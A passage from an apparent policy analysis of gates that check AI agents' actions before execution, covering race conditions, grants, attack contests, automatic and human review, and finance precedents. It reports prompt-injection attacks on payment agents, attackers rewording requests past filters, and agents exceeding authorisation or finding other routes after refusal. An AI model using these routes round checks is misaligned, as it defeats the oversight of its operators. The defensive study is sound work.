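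The second check works only if nothing can change between the check and the effect. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a live test in which one agent session read a protected file and asked for permission to overwrite it. Before that request was approved, another session got permission and saved a newer version of the file. When the first request was approved, the software rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permission. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. The test was a single run, so it shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

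*Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) states formally that the check and the change must form one indivisible step, F(s, a) = (d, s′), where s is the current state, a the action, d the decision and s′ the resulting state. No other event may come between d and s′. If the decision is to refuse, the state does not change. If the decision is to ask a person, the only change is a new entry in the list of pending requests.

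A single computer can do this easily for a file. It is harder for a breaker several kilometres away, because the gate works from a copy of the breaker's state that may be slightly out of date. D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, measured the effect on emulated and physical industrial equipment. Whenever the last check used a copy, a command could still go through after an operator had paused the machine. The pause could come anywhere from a few milliseconds to over 100 milliseconds after the agent had submitted the command.

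Only a check inside the controller, the small computer that drives the machine, closed the gap. The best version gave each state a version number. In the breaker example, the command would read "open breaker 12 if its state is still version 418", and the controller would reject the command if anything had changed since that version. This also detected pauses that an operator had made and then lifted, which an ordinary check of the current state missed. If a technician locks breaker 12 and unlocks it two minutes later, the state looks the same as before, but the agent planned its command without knowing why the technician stepped in.

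D'Agati and colleagues stress that these are prototype results with software controllers and do not certify safety. The fix also covers only the state that the controller owns. Breaker 12's controller tracks whether the breaker is locked, but another device probably measures the load on Line 8, so a small gap would remain for the load. The protective relays would have to cover that gap.

Grants can also lapse too easily. When D'Agati and colleagues used one version number for the whole system, unrelated updates cancelled every valid command in the worst case. Tracking only the values that a command depended on solved this, except where a value changed continuously. For example, a load reading that moved from 45.1% to 45.2% would cancel the grant. Tracking whether the command's condition was still true fixed this too, but the database had to do more work as conditions accumulated.

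EBL-Core's standard profile requires the evidence and context to be identical at approval and at use. A power company that applied this literally and recorded the exact load percentage would lose almost every grant before 06:00, because the load would change after approval. To keep its grants valid, it would have to record "Line 8 has room for Line 7's load" instead.

Single-use grants also limit the damage after somebody withdraws an agent's permission. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) cites Parakhin's analysis of credentials limited only by time. The number of unauthorised actions they allow grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the credential's lifetime. At ten actions a second, a credential with a minute left allows 600 more. Limiting the number of uses caps the total at any speed, and a single-use grant caps it at one.

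The same paper warns that checking every step as it happens can make a job fail partway. The agent might open breaker 12, and the gate might then refuse its command to close the earthing switch that would make the line safe to touch. The crew would arrive to find the line disconnected but not safe. The operator should therefore decide in advance how people will finish or reverse an interrupted job.

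### What the EBL-Core tests cover

Wu and colleagues built a small Python program to try out their specification on one kind of action, money transfers. In their example, a company's finance department may send Alice up to 10,000 units of a digital currency, and the agent proposes to send her 7,500. If anyone changes the recipient to Bob after the approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate blocks the transfer.

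They ran four sets of tests:

- 34 fixed cases, including valid, malformed and forbidden requests. All gave the expected decision and reason.
- 15 checks on the life of a decision and its grant, such as altering a decision record or reusing a spent grant. All gave the expected result.
- 100 trials in which 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once. Exactly one succeeded each time.
- 100 races between using a grant and revoking it. No payment went through after a revocation.

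The tests of simultaneous use matter most, because a gate that only checked whether a grant was unused could let two requests through before marking it as used. However, the protected "effect" was a test entry in the same program's memory, and the program used a lock to keep other requests out. The tests therefore did not cover the problem of a distant controller that D'Agati and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues leave physical equipment to future work.

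They also acknowledge that the tests do not show that the program is ready for real use or that a real installation would be secure. The tests also cannot establish that the basic policy is sound or settle the questions about intent, evidence and physical results that the design leaves open. The program that checks decisions is not independent of the program that makes them, because the two share some code.

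All four authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, so a regulator should want another team to build and test the design before relying on it. In the meantime, a drafter could borrow its four levels of conformance:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 0 | A decision with a stated reason, and refusal when the check cannot be completed |
| 1 | A decision tied to one exact action, with the policies and evidence recorded |
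| 2 | A single-use grant and a second check at the moment of use |
| 3 | An independent checker and published tests |

Wu and colleagues set level 2 as the minimum for claiming full conformance. A law could require level 2's properties for grave actions without naming EBL-Core. The law would still need the inspector's search for other routes to the breaker, because no level covers those routes.

### The Open Agent Passport contest

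EBL-Core has been tested only on its authors' own cases. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport against paid attackers. Their success rate was 74.6% under the permissive policy, while none of 879 attempts succeeded under the restrictive one. This difference seems to show what a pre-execution control adds, but the contest did not isolate the control's effect.

The same checking software ran under both policies. The permissive policy let the agent pay anyone, up to high limits, so a successful attack under it broke no rule the software was supposed to enforce. In 202 of the 788 attempts, the model made no payment request. The other 586 reached the check, which allowed 581 and refused five.

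The restrictive policy gave the agent no permission to pay anybody and set its spending limit at $0, so it would have blocked legitimate payments too. The contest therefore shows that the software enforced a total ban against people who were trying hard to break it, but not that the software can distinguish bad payments from good ones.

Uchibeke had no ordinary customers in the contest, so there is no way to calculate how much legitimate work the check would refuse. The median delay of 53 milliseconds includes only processing on the server, not the trip across the internet. A version that ran locally took a median of 174 milliseconds, mostly because it started a separate program for each check.

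Uchibeke discloses in the paper that he founded APort Technologies, which develops and operates the system. Anyone may use the specification for free, but the company still gains if regulators or customers decide they need such a check.

In a follow-up, *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) addressed the biggest flaw by comparing runs with and without the check under the same policy. He replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs (about 0.18%) without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

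This is much better evidence that the control itself works, but the benefit is far smaller than the original contest suggested. The models rarely tried to pay a forbidden recipient in the first place. Even so, at a rate of 0.18%, a million such attacks would produce about 1,800 forbidden payments. That estimate is rough because two of the 790 attack sessions produced half of the bad outcomes. The zero is also uncertain, and Uchibeke calculates that the true rate could be as high as 0.38% of sessions.

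The check reached zero while still letting 25,370 payments through. It denied 187 of the 25,640 payment calls it evaluated, 148 of them because the recipient was forbidden. These numbers do not give a false-alarm rate, because every message came from an attacker and Uchibeke did not judge which payments were legitimate.

At the level with the most detailed payment rules, 809 of 1,293 attack messages persuaded all 14 models to pay the one approved recipient. The check allowed those payments because the policy did, so an attacker who controlled the approved account would have been paid every time. The test also replayed old messages, so attackers could not change their approach after a refusal.

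### Harm built from permitted steps

The original Open Agent Passport checks each tool call separately. If payments are limited to $1,000 each, an agent can make twelve payments of $900 and send $10,800 without breaking a rule. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness, and a draft of the next version keeps running totals.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026) makes the agent's earlier actions an input to each decision. In EBL-Core's function, they would form part of Ctx. The gate could then add up the day's payments and refuse any that would take the total over a daily cap. It must update the total in the same step as the payment. Otherwise, if two $600 payments arrived together, the gate could check both against a total of zero and allow both despite a $1,000 cap.

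The gate can prevent some harms caused by a combination of actions by checking only the current state, without a history of earlier actions. Suppose breakers 12 and 15 carry a hospital's only two power supplies. If one breaker is already open, a rule that the hospital must keep at least one supply will block a command to open the other, no matter who opened the first.

A check needs to consider an agent's earlier steps when the current state does not reveal the danger. For example, a hospital agent with permission to read patients' files and email a contractor could send the contractor a patient's file. *VIGIL* (2026) offers a language for rules about a whole run, which can require one step before another or forbid certain data from ever reaching certain places. The hospital could require the agent to remove names from a file before emailing anything based on it. VIGIL records each step and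 turns every decision into a single query to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

A human approver needs to see the agent's earlier steps as well. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval stage through a series of innocent-looking steps that together break a rule. An approver who sees only the last step has little reason to object.

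The history can be incomplete. AARM's history covers one session, so an agent could start a new session with an empty one, and two agents could split the payments between them. The gate should therefore keep totals for each account or piece of equipment, so that restarting the agent doesn't reset them. These totals would still miss a plan spread over several companies whose gates share no records.

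### Policies written afresh for each task

Fixed rules are awkward for general-purpose agents because the right limits depend on the task. An agent should be able to send money if the user asked it to refund a customer, but not if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write a new policy for each task.

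The model that writes the policy receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or web pages, so an attacker has no easy way to influence it. Ordinary software then enforces the policy on every tool call. If the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy would make the agent list recent transactions first. It would then allow a payment only to a sender on that list and only for an amount on it. For Line 7, the policy might make the agent read the repair order and then allow a single command to open the breaker named in the order.

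Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two public sets of tasks, AgentDojo and Toolathlon. They assumed an attacker already fully controlled the agent, and counted an attack as blocked only if no permitted sequence of calls could carry it out. The table compares Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools, also written by a model for each task, and with no policy. The AgentDojo ranges cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures come from Gemini 3.8 Flash alone.

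| | AgentDojo: 97 short tasks | Toolathlon: 108 long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked by Sapien | 93–95% | 65% |
| Attacks blocked by a list of permitted tools | 83–87% | 32% |
| Tasks completed with Sapien, compared with no policy | 1–5 fewer | Within 4% |
| Average time per task with Sapien | 66–144 seconds | 679 seconds |
| Average time per task with no policy | 12–62 seconds | 548 seconds |

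On a smaller sample of Toolathlon tasks, the share of blocked attacks ranged from 62.5% to 85% depending on the model. The long tasks were harder to protect because the attacks misused tools that the job needed. Most of the added time went into writing the policy, while deterministic checks on a call took less than a millisecond.

Unlike the Open Agent Passport contest, this study also measured what happened with no attacker present. On the long tasks, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84% of these blocks within one retry. Blocks were rare on the short tasks but did more harm, and 11 of the 20 short tasks with a block failed. Some failures came from small misunderstandings, such as a policy that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

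The weakness is that a model can write the wrong policy. The policy may be too loose, for example naming the folder an agent may write to but not the file. A fairly vague request, such as "get Line 7 ready", also produces a broad policy. Most of the attacks that got through, 82% on the short tasks and 84% on the long ones, depended on meaning, such as false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write. Sapien also cannot make an agent do its job. If an attacker persuades the agent to stop work, the agent makes no forbidden call and the repair doesn't happen.

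These policies are best used as local policy, the P in EBL-Core's function. A mistake in P could cause a needless refusal or leave out a useful limit, but it could not permit anything that K forbids. K should be a fixed text that people have read and tested, since an inspector can't examine a policy that a model hasn't written yet.

### When refusing is also dangerous

EBL-Core is fail-closed, so it refuses an action if the evidence is unknown or the gate cannot finish the check. The Open Agent Passport does the same by default. Operators can set it to fail-open during development or migration, and the log records that choice.

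Both settings give an attacker something to aim for. If a gate fails open, an attacker can crash it and then send the harmful command. If it fails closed, crashing it stops the company's work. For a breaker, the safer setting depends on the command:

| Request while the gate is down | Safer response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the load on Line 8 | Allow | It changes nothing, and staff need the figure |
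| Open breaker 12 for the planned repair | Refuse | The crew can wait |
| Open breaker 12 because Line 7 is overheating | Leave it to a protective relay or a person | Waiting for the gate could start a fire |
| Close breaker 12 after the repair | Refuse | Someone may still be touching the line |

A law should therefore set the response for each kind of action rather than for the gate as a whole. It should also keep the fastest safety functions outside the gate. D'Agati and colleagues leave split-second safety functions in the machine's controller and use their own software for commands that can wait between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

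A working gate can also block an action that should be allowed in an emergency. Suppose a storm brings down part of Line 7 near a school, and the relays do not react. Opening breaker 12 would put Line 8 at 110%, which K forbids. The control-room engineer may reasonably prefer a short overload to a live cable on the ground. Local rules cannot weaken K, so any exception must be written into K before the storm. It might let a named engineer overload a neighbouring line to 115% for ten minutes when life is in danger.

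Under EBL-Core, an emergency command is a new action and needs its own decision, even if a planned repair has already been approved. But the policy can require less evidence in an emergency, such as one engineer's confirmation instead of a repair order, so the decision need not be slow.

None of this helps if the gate is down. The company then needs a manual control that staff can use without the gate and that the agent cannot reach. This is a second route to the breaker, so it belongs on the inspector's list, and the law should limit it:

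- Only a person can declare an emergency. An agent that could do so would have a way around every refusal.
- The override works on one breaker at a time and can open it but not close it.
- It switches itself off after a set period, such as 30 minutes.
- Using it alerts a second person immediately and leads to a review afterwards.

These limits would make it harder for an intruder with an engineer's login to black out a town, though a determined one could still cut power to a street. The reviews can also help staff find faults in the ordinary policy. If they need the override every week, the policy is probably refusing commands it should allow.

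When the gate comes back online, every grant from before the failure should lapse, because staff may have moved breakers by hand in the meantime. The agent would have to read the current state of the grid and apply again.

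## False alarms and human approval

When a gate stops harmless actions, someone has to review them, and the review work per harmful action caught grows quickly as real harm becomes rarer. In a hypothetical company, agents take 10 million actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The company's gate catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest, which produces about 10,000 false alarms a day for about 10 real catches. At three minutes each, the false alarms take 500 hours to review, enough to occupy 63 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Each reviewer would handle 160 cases a shift and see a harmful action about once every six shifts.

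The share of alarms that are real is

hs / (hs + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of all actions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful actions that the control catches, and f is the share of harmless actions that it wrongly stops. Here h is one in a million, and about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Raising s to 100% would barely change that. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million.

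Checking fewer actions is easier. The second column below covers a check of only the riskiest 100,000 actions and assumes that they include all 10 harmful ones. The third column assumes that three of the harmful actions fall outside that group.

| | Every action | Riskiest 100,000 | Riskiest 100,000, with three harmful actions outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions checked | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.9 |
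| False alarms | About 10,000 | About 100 | About 100 |
| Time to review the false alarms | 500 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |

In the third column, three harmful actions run unchecked every day, and the reviewers can't tell this from their workload. Spot checks would rarely catch them, because a random sample of 10,000 unchecked actions would have about a 0.3% chance of including any of the three. The company would have to learn about them from accidents and near misses.

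The calculation also assumes that the control is as accurate on risky actions as on others. It may well be less accurate, since a legitimate bulk deletion looks much like a malicious one. If it wrongly stopped 1% of the riskiest actions, review would take 50 hours a day instead of five.

Real controls can perform worse than the hypothetical one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Its faster, stricter first stage missed 6.6% of the unauthorised actions but wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones. On 10 million actions a day, the full check would raise about 40,000 false alarms a day and the first stage about 850,000.

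Most false alarms need not reach a person, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job. Claude Code calls in the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a confined area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would previously have interrupted a user. A second AI agent approved 713 of them and refused seven, and only three reached a person. At three minutes per action, this cuts human review from 36 hours to nine minutes.

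The saving depends on the second agent's judgment. It refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving commands. Its performance may be good enough for ordinary coding, but a drafter has to ask whether a person would do better at judging the grave actions that the earlier tiers reserve for human approval.

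### What a reviewer needs

An engineer can't judge a request that reads "Allow sw_ctl 12 0 0600?" For the planned repair, a useful screen would give her:

- the exact effect: breaker 12 opens at 06:00, Line 7 goes dead and Line 8 rises to 75% of its capacity
- the reason: the repair order itself, with the name of the planner who issued it
- the alternatives: do the work at night when the load is lower, or postpone it
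- the time available: she has until 05:30 to answer
- her authority: she can refuse without asking her manager.

Many current approval prompts give only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and computer files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action may leave out information needed to judge it, such as the fact that the hospital depends on breakers 12 and 15.

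*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving reviewers a panel that shows the agent's reasoning and earlier steps, and a button to modify the request as well as approve or reject it. The button is a good idea, but reviewers should treat the reasoning with some care, because an agent that has misunderstood its task or been tricked by an attacker can argue persuasively that the action is fine. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automatic check. A human reviewer should likewise start from the repair order rather than the agent's summary of it.

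A person approving an action needs to know whether they can undo it if it turns out to be a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission prompts should show how recoverable an action is, so that people don't treat all deletions alike.

### Do people catch the errors?

The most direct test comes from a company with a stake in the result. Anthropic wanted to make its automatic check the default in Claude Code, replacing approval by users. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

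| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automatic check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers had none of their own data at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how many harmless ones either side would have refused. Even so, Anthropic's commercial interest in the product isn't enough reason to dismiss such a large gap.

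In an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people did better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these. They read descriptions in plain language, had only 18 decisions to make and had little else to do. Any of these conditions, or the milder nature of the actions, could explain the better result. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome.

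Older research is mostly about advice, and it has found automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals because the AI system was simulated, but the experiment suggests that hiring experts only partly solves the problem.

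*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with correct computer alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts, with up to 120 people in each comparison. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the system failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no system. A gate could likewise lead control room staff to miss more errors, because they may stop watching the commands it lets through.

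Training does not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors who had been trained to use AI tools. Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 44 participants, all registered to practise in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, doctors who received correct suggestions scored 84.9%, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because both groups had AI advice, the trial measures how much bad advice lowers scores, not whether doctors do better without AI.

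Some evidence points the other way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Their training in weapons and AI may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The difference could also reflect who was in the sample, since cadets choose a military career and fewer than half of those invited took part.

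The broadest critique is Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of the three approaches requires. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override algorithms that assess defendants, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing, and such refusals can also be mistakes.

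Green also mentions a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence is about predicting outcomes that nobody can look up in advance, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green's pessimism therefore applies less to approvals where the reviewer has reliable independent information and time to use it, as when an engineer can look up which breaker feeds Line 7. A clerk who has only the information the agent provides is in much the same position as the judges.

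### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in an earlier engineering post, it reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if nearly all requests are harmless, a careful person will approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the human's role is a formality. It would be a mistake for a law to set a minimum refusal rate on this basis, since reviewers could meet it by refusing harmless requests.

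Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Almost half of users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of those rules are broad enough to permit almost anything.

Experienced users approve agent actions automatically more often than new users do, but they aren't necessarily neglecting their agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this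 as a switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep a project moving. Both explanations are probably true of some users. Like a kill switch, stepping in can't replace prior approval for grave actions.

### Remedies for weak review

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports sending people fewer requests, but the results also depend on how an operator reduces them. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the participants blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 59.6% for people who decided on each request individually. They had chosen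 "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group later.

OpenAI's documentation instead suggests widening the sandbox until common safe work needs no review. The electricity company could let its agent read every meter freely and require an engineer's approval only for switching commands. This removes unnecessary requests, whereas most of Yan's participants had only postponed theirs.

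An operator can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some products that work this way. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently read them, though they may reject plans more often because the work is poor than because it is dangerous. The gate would still have to check each command against the approved plan.

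The best-supported change to the review itself is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's suggestion. Green cites two studies in which this improved decisions made with an algorithm's help. An engineer could receive the repair order for Line 7 and type the breaker she would open. If she typed 12 and the agent had proposed 21, the gate would hold the command. This takes longer than pressing "approve", so it suits a few serious actions better than hundreds of routine ones.

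In theory, two independent reviewers should catch more bad requests than one. If each catches 60% and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 16%. If each catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, together they miss about 75%. But their mistakes will be related if both read the same misleading screen. None of the experiments above tested pairs, and the EU's two-person check has no results yet. The second reviewer would be most useful with a different source of information, such as a phone call to the repair crew.

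Anthropic's experiment consisted of planted test cases, so there is evidence for using them to measure review. The experiment wasn't designed to show whether they also keep reviewers alert, but they would at least make bad requests less rare. If one request in every 50 were a test, a reviewer at the invented company would see about three tests a day, compared with one real bad request every six shifts. The tests must be harmless even if someone approves them. Anthropic's research firm changed only the text on the screen, and a live gate could ensure that a test request never receives an execution grant.

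A delay before irreversible steps is a plausible safeguard, but these studies provide no experimental support for it. The delay helps only if someone who could object is notified. For example, a hospital could hold every bulk deletion for 24 hours and notify the records office, giving staff a day to object. Urgent commands would need the emergency override.

Refusing a request automatically when nobody answers in time is mainly a matter of principle, since a request that nobody read hasn't been approved. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent pause in this case. The rule also makes understaffing visible. If the invented company employed 30 reviewers instead of 63, about half of the stopped actions would time out, and managers would either hire more reviewers or press the existing ones to approve faster. An inspector should therefore check the time spent per request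 as well as the number of timeouts.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies permission, so a refusal also has to cover other ways of producing the same effect. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent open a breaker, the gate should stop the agent from opening it with a new script. The gate should also limit repeat requests so that the agent can't keep asking until a tired reviewer approves.

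### Who answers for an approval

Supporters value human approval for accountability as well as for catching errors. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that pauses before potentially destructive actions. In the demonstration, an attacker rewords a request to get past the first filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database. The deletion doesn't go ahead until a person confirms it. Shlomov and colleagues say this prevents such actions from going ahead without "oversight or accountability by the operator". They don't test whether the person would notice the problem. But a named approver can explain a decision to an investigator, and can refuse for a reason that the policy doesn't cover. The military bills that demand human judgment over lethal force rest on a similar idea.

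Green thinks this arrangement often protects the wrong people. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, and the chief called their investigative work "sloppy". The officers did make a serious mistake, but it was the department that had chosen to use the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

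The same dispute arises in medicine. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows her hospital's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient's chest pain. The decision is formally hers, but automation bias can't be reliably removed, and a heavy workload makes it worse. No-fault compensation would pay the patient without requiring proof that the doctor was negligent, but it wouldn't by itself give the hospital a reason to improve her working conditions.

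The Decoder reports that Anthropic advises policymakers not to require manual approval of every action, because it adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Like other developers, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells agents that are more useful when nobody interrupts them. But independent evidence on automation bias also supports this advice, and Anthropic does recommend that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

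Green would shift the burden of justification to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, a government agency would have to publish a written justification, including evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get approval after public review. A law on AI actions could adopt the evidence requirement. An operator that wanted human approval to count as a safeguard would have to plant bad requests among its reviewers' normal caseload and show how many they catch.

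The same records would help divide blame fairly. Suppose an engineer approves a command to open breaker 21, and a hospital loses power. If her screen said that breaker 21 supplies the hospital and she had an hour to think about it, she should be held responsible for the approval. If the screen showed only a command code and it was her 150th request that day, the company should be held responsible instead.

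## Mandatory blocking in finance, rail and nuclear weapons

The US government already requires automatic controls that block certain stock orders, train movements and nuclear detonations before they happen. These controls were not designed for AI agents, but they have been running for years, and one of them failed publicly at great expense. They are therefore better evidence about mandates than a contest set up by a control's own designer.

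### Stock orders

Investors trade on a US stock exchange through a broker that is a member of the exchange. By 2010, many brokers let hedge funds and other customers trade electronically under the broker's identification code, and some brokers applied no checks before the orders reached the exchange. Traders called this "naked" access. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, cited an estimate that naked access accounted for 38% of daily share trading. The broker was legally responsible for all of these orders, even those it did not know about.

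The SEC ended the practice with the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). No single accident led to it. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, mentions a day in September 2008 when Google's shares fell 93% at one point because one firm had sent a flood of mistaken orders. It also mentions May 6, 2010, when the whole market dropped more than 5% in minutes and then recovered, though the SEC had already proposed the rule by then. The SEC was also worried about worse accidents to come. If a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and staff took two minutes to notice, the orders would be worth

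1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Brokers have had to comply since 2011. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to stop an order before it reaches the market if it would break a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price, size or similarity to an earlier order suggests a mistake. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a broker can't just accept a hedge fund's word that it checks its own orders. However, a broker may hand particular checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The broker must also review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

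The SEC estimated that the technology would cost the average broker about $51,000 to set up and $47,300 a year to run, or about $70 million and $65 million across all 1,375 brokers. Three commenters expected to pay far more, from $500,000 to over $2 million a year. The SEC's figures are lower partly because they are averages. In its illustration, 95% of brokers already have a system and pay about $39,500 to upgrade it, while the other 5% pay about $270,000 to build one. The cost of a mandate on AI actions would likewise depend on how many operators already have a working gate. The SEC also acknowledged that the checks would slow trading and might drive out some smaller firms.

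The SEC's best argument for a compulsory rule was about competition. Some brokers had refused to offer naked access because they thought it was too dangerous, and the SEC feared that pressure from less careful rivals would force them to offer it. An operator whose AI agent pauses for a check could similarly lose customers to a faster competitor.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. On August 1, 2012, just over a year after the rule began to apply, a fault in the router cost Knight more than $460 million.

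The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The feature used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the feature. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old feature started trading and did not stop when the customers' orders were complete.

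In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders became more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It did have controls, but none of them stopped the orders:

| What Knight had | Why it did not help |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The fault was in the router, after these checks |
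| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and these had |
| A $2 million limit on the account where unexplained trades collected | Nothing connected the limit to the program sending the orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades already made, gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind on busy days |
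| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them |

The SEC's example of a missing check is one that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In its simplest form, the router would send another order only if

F + O ≤ Q

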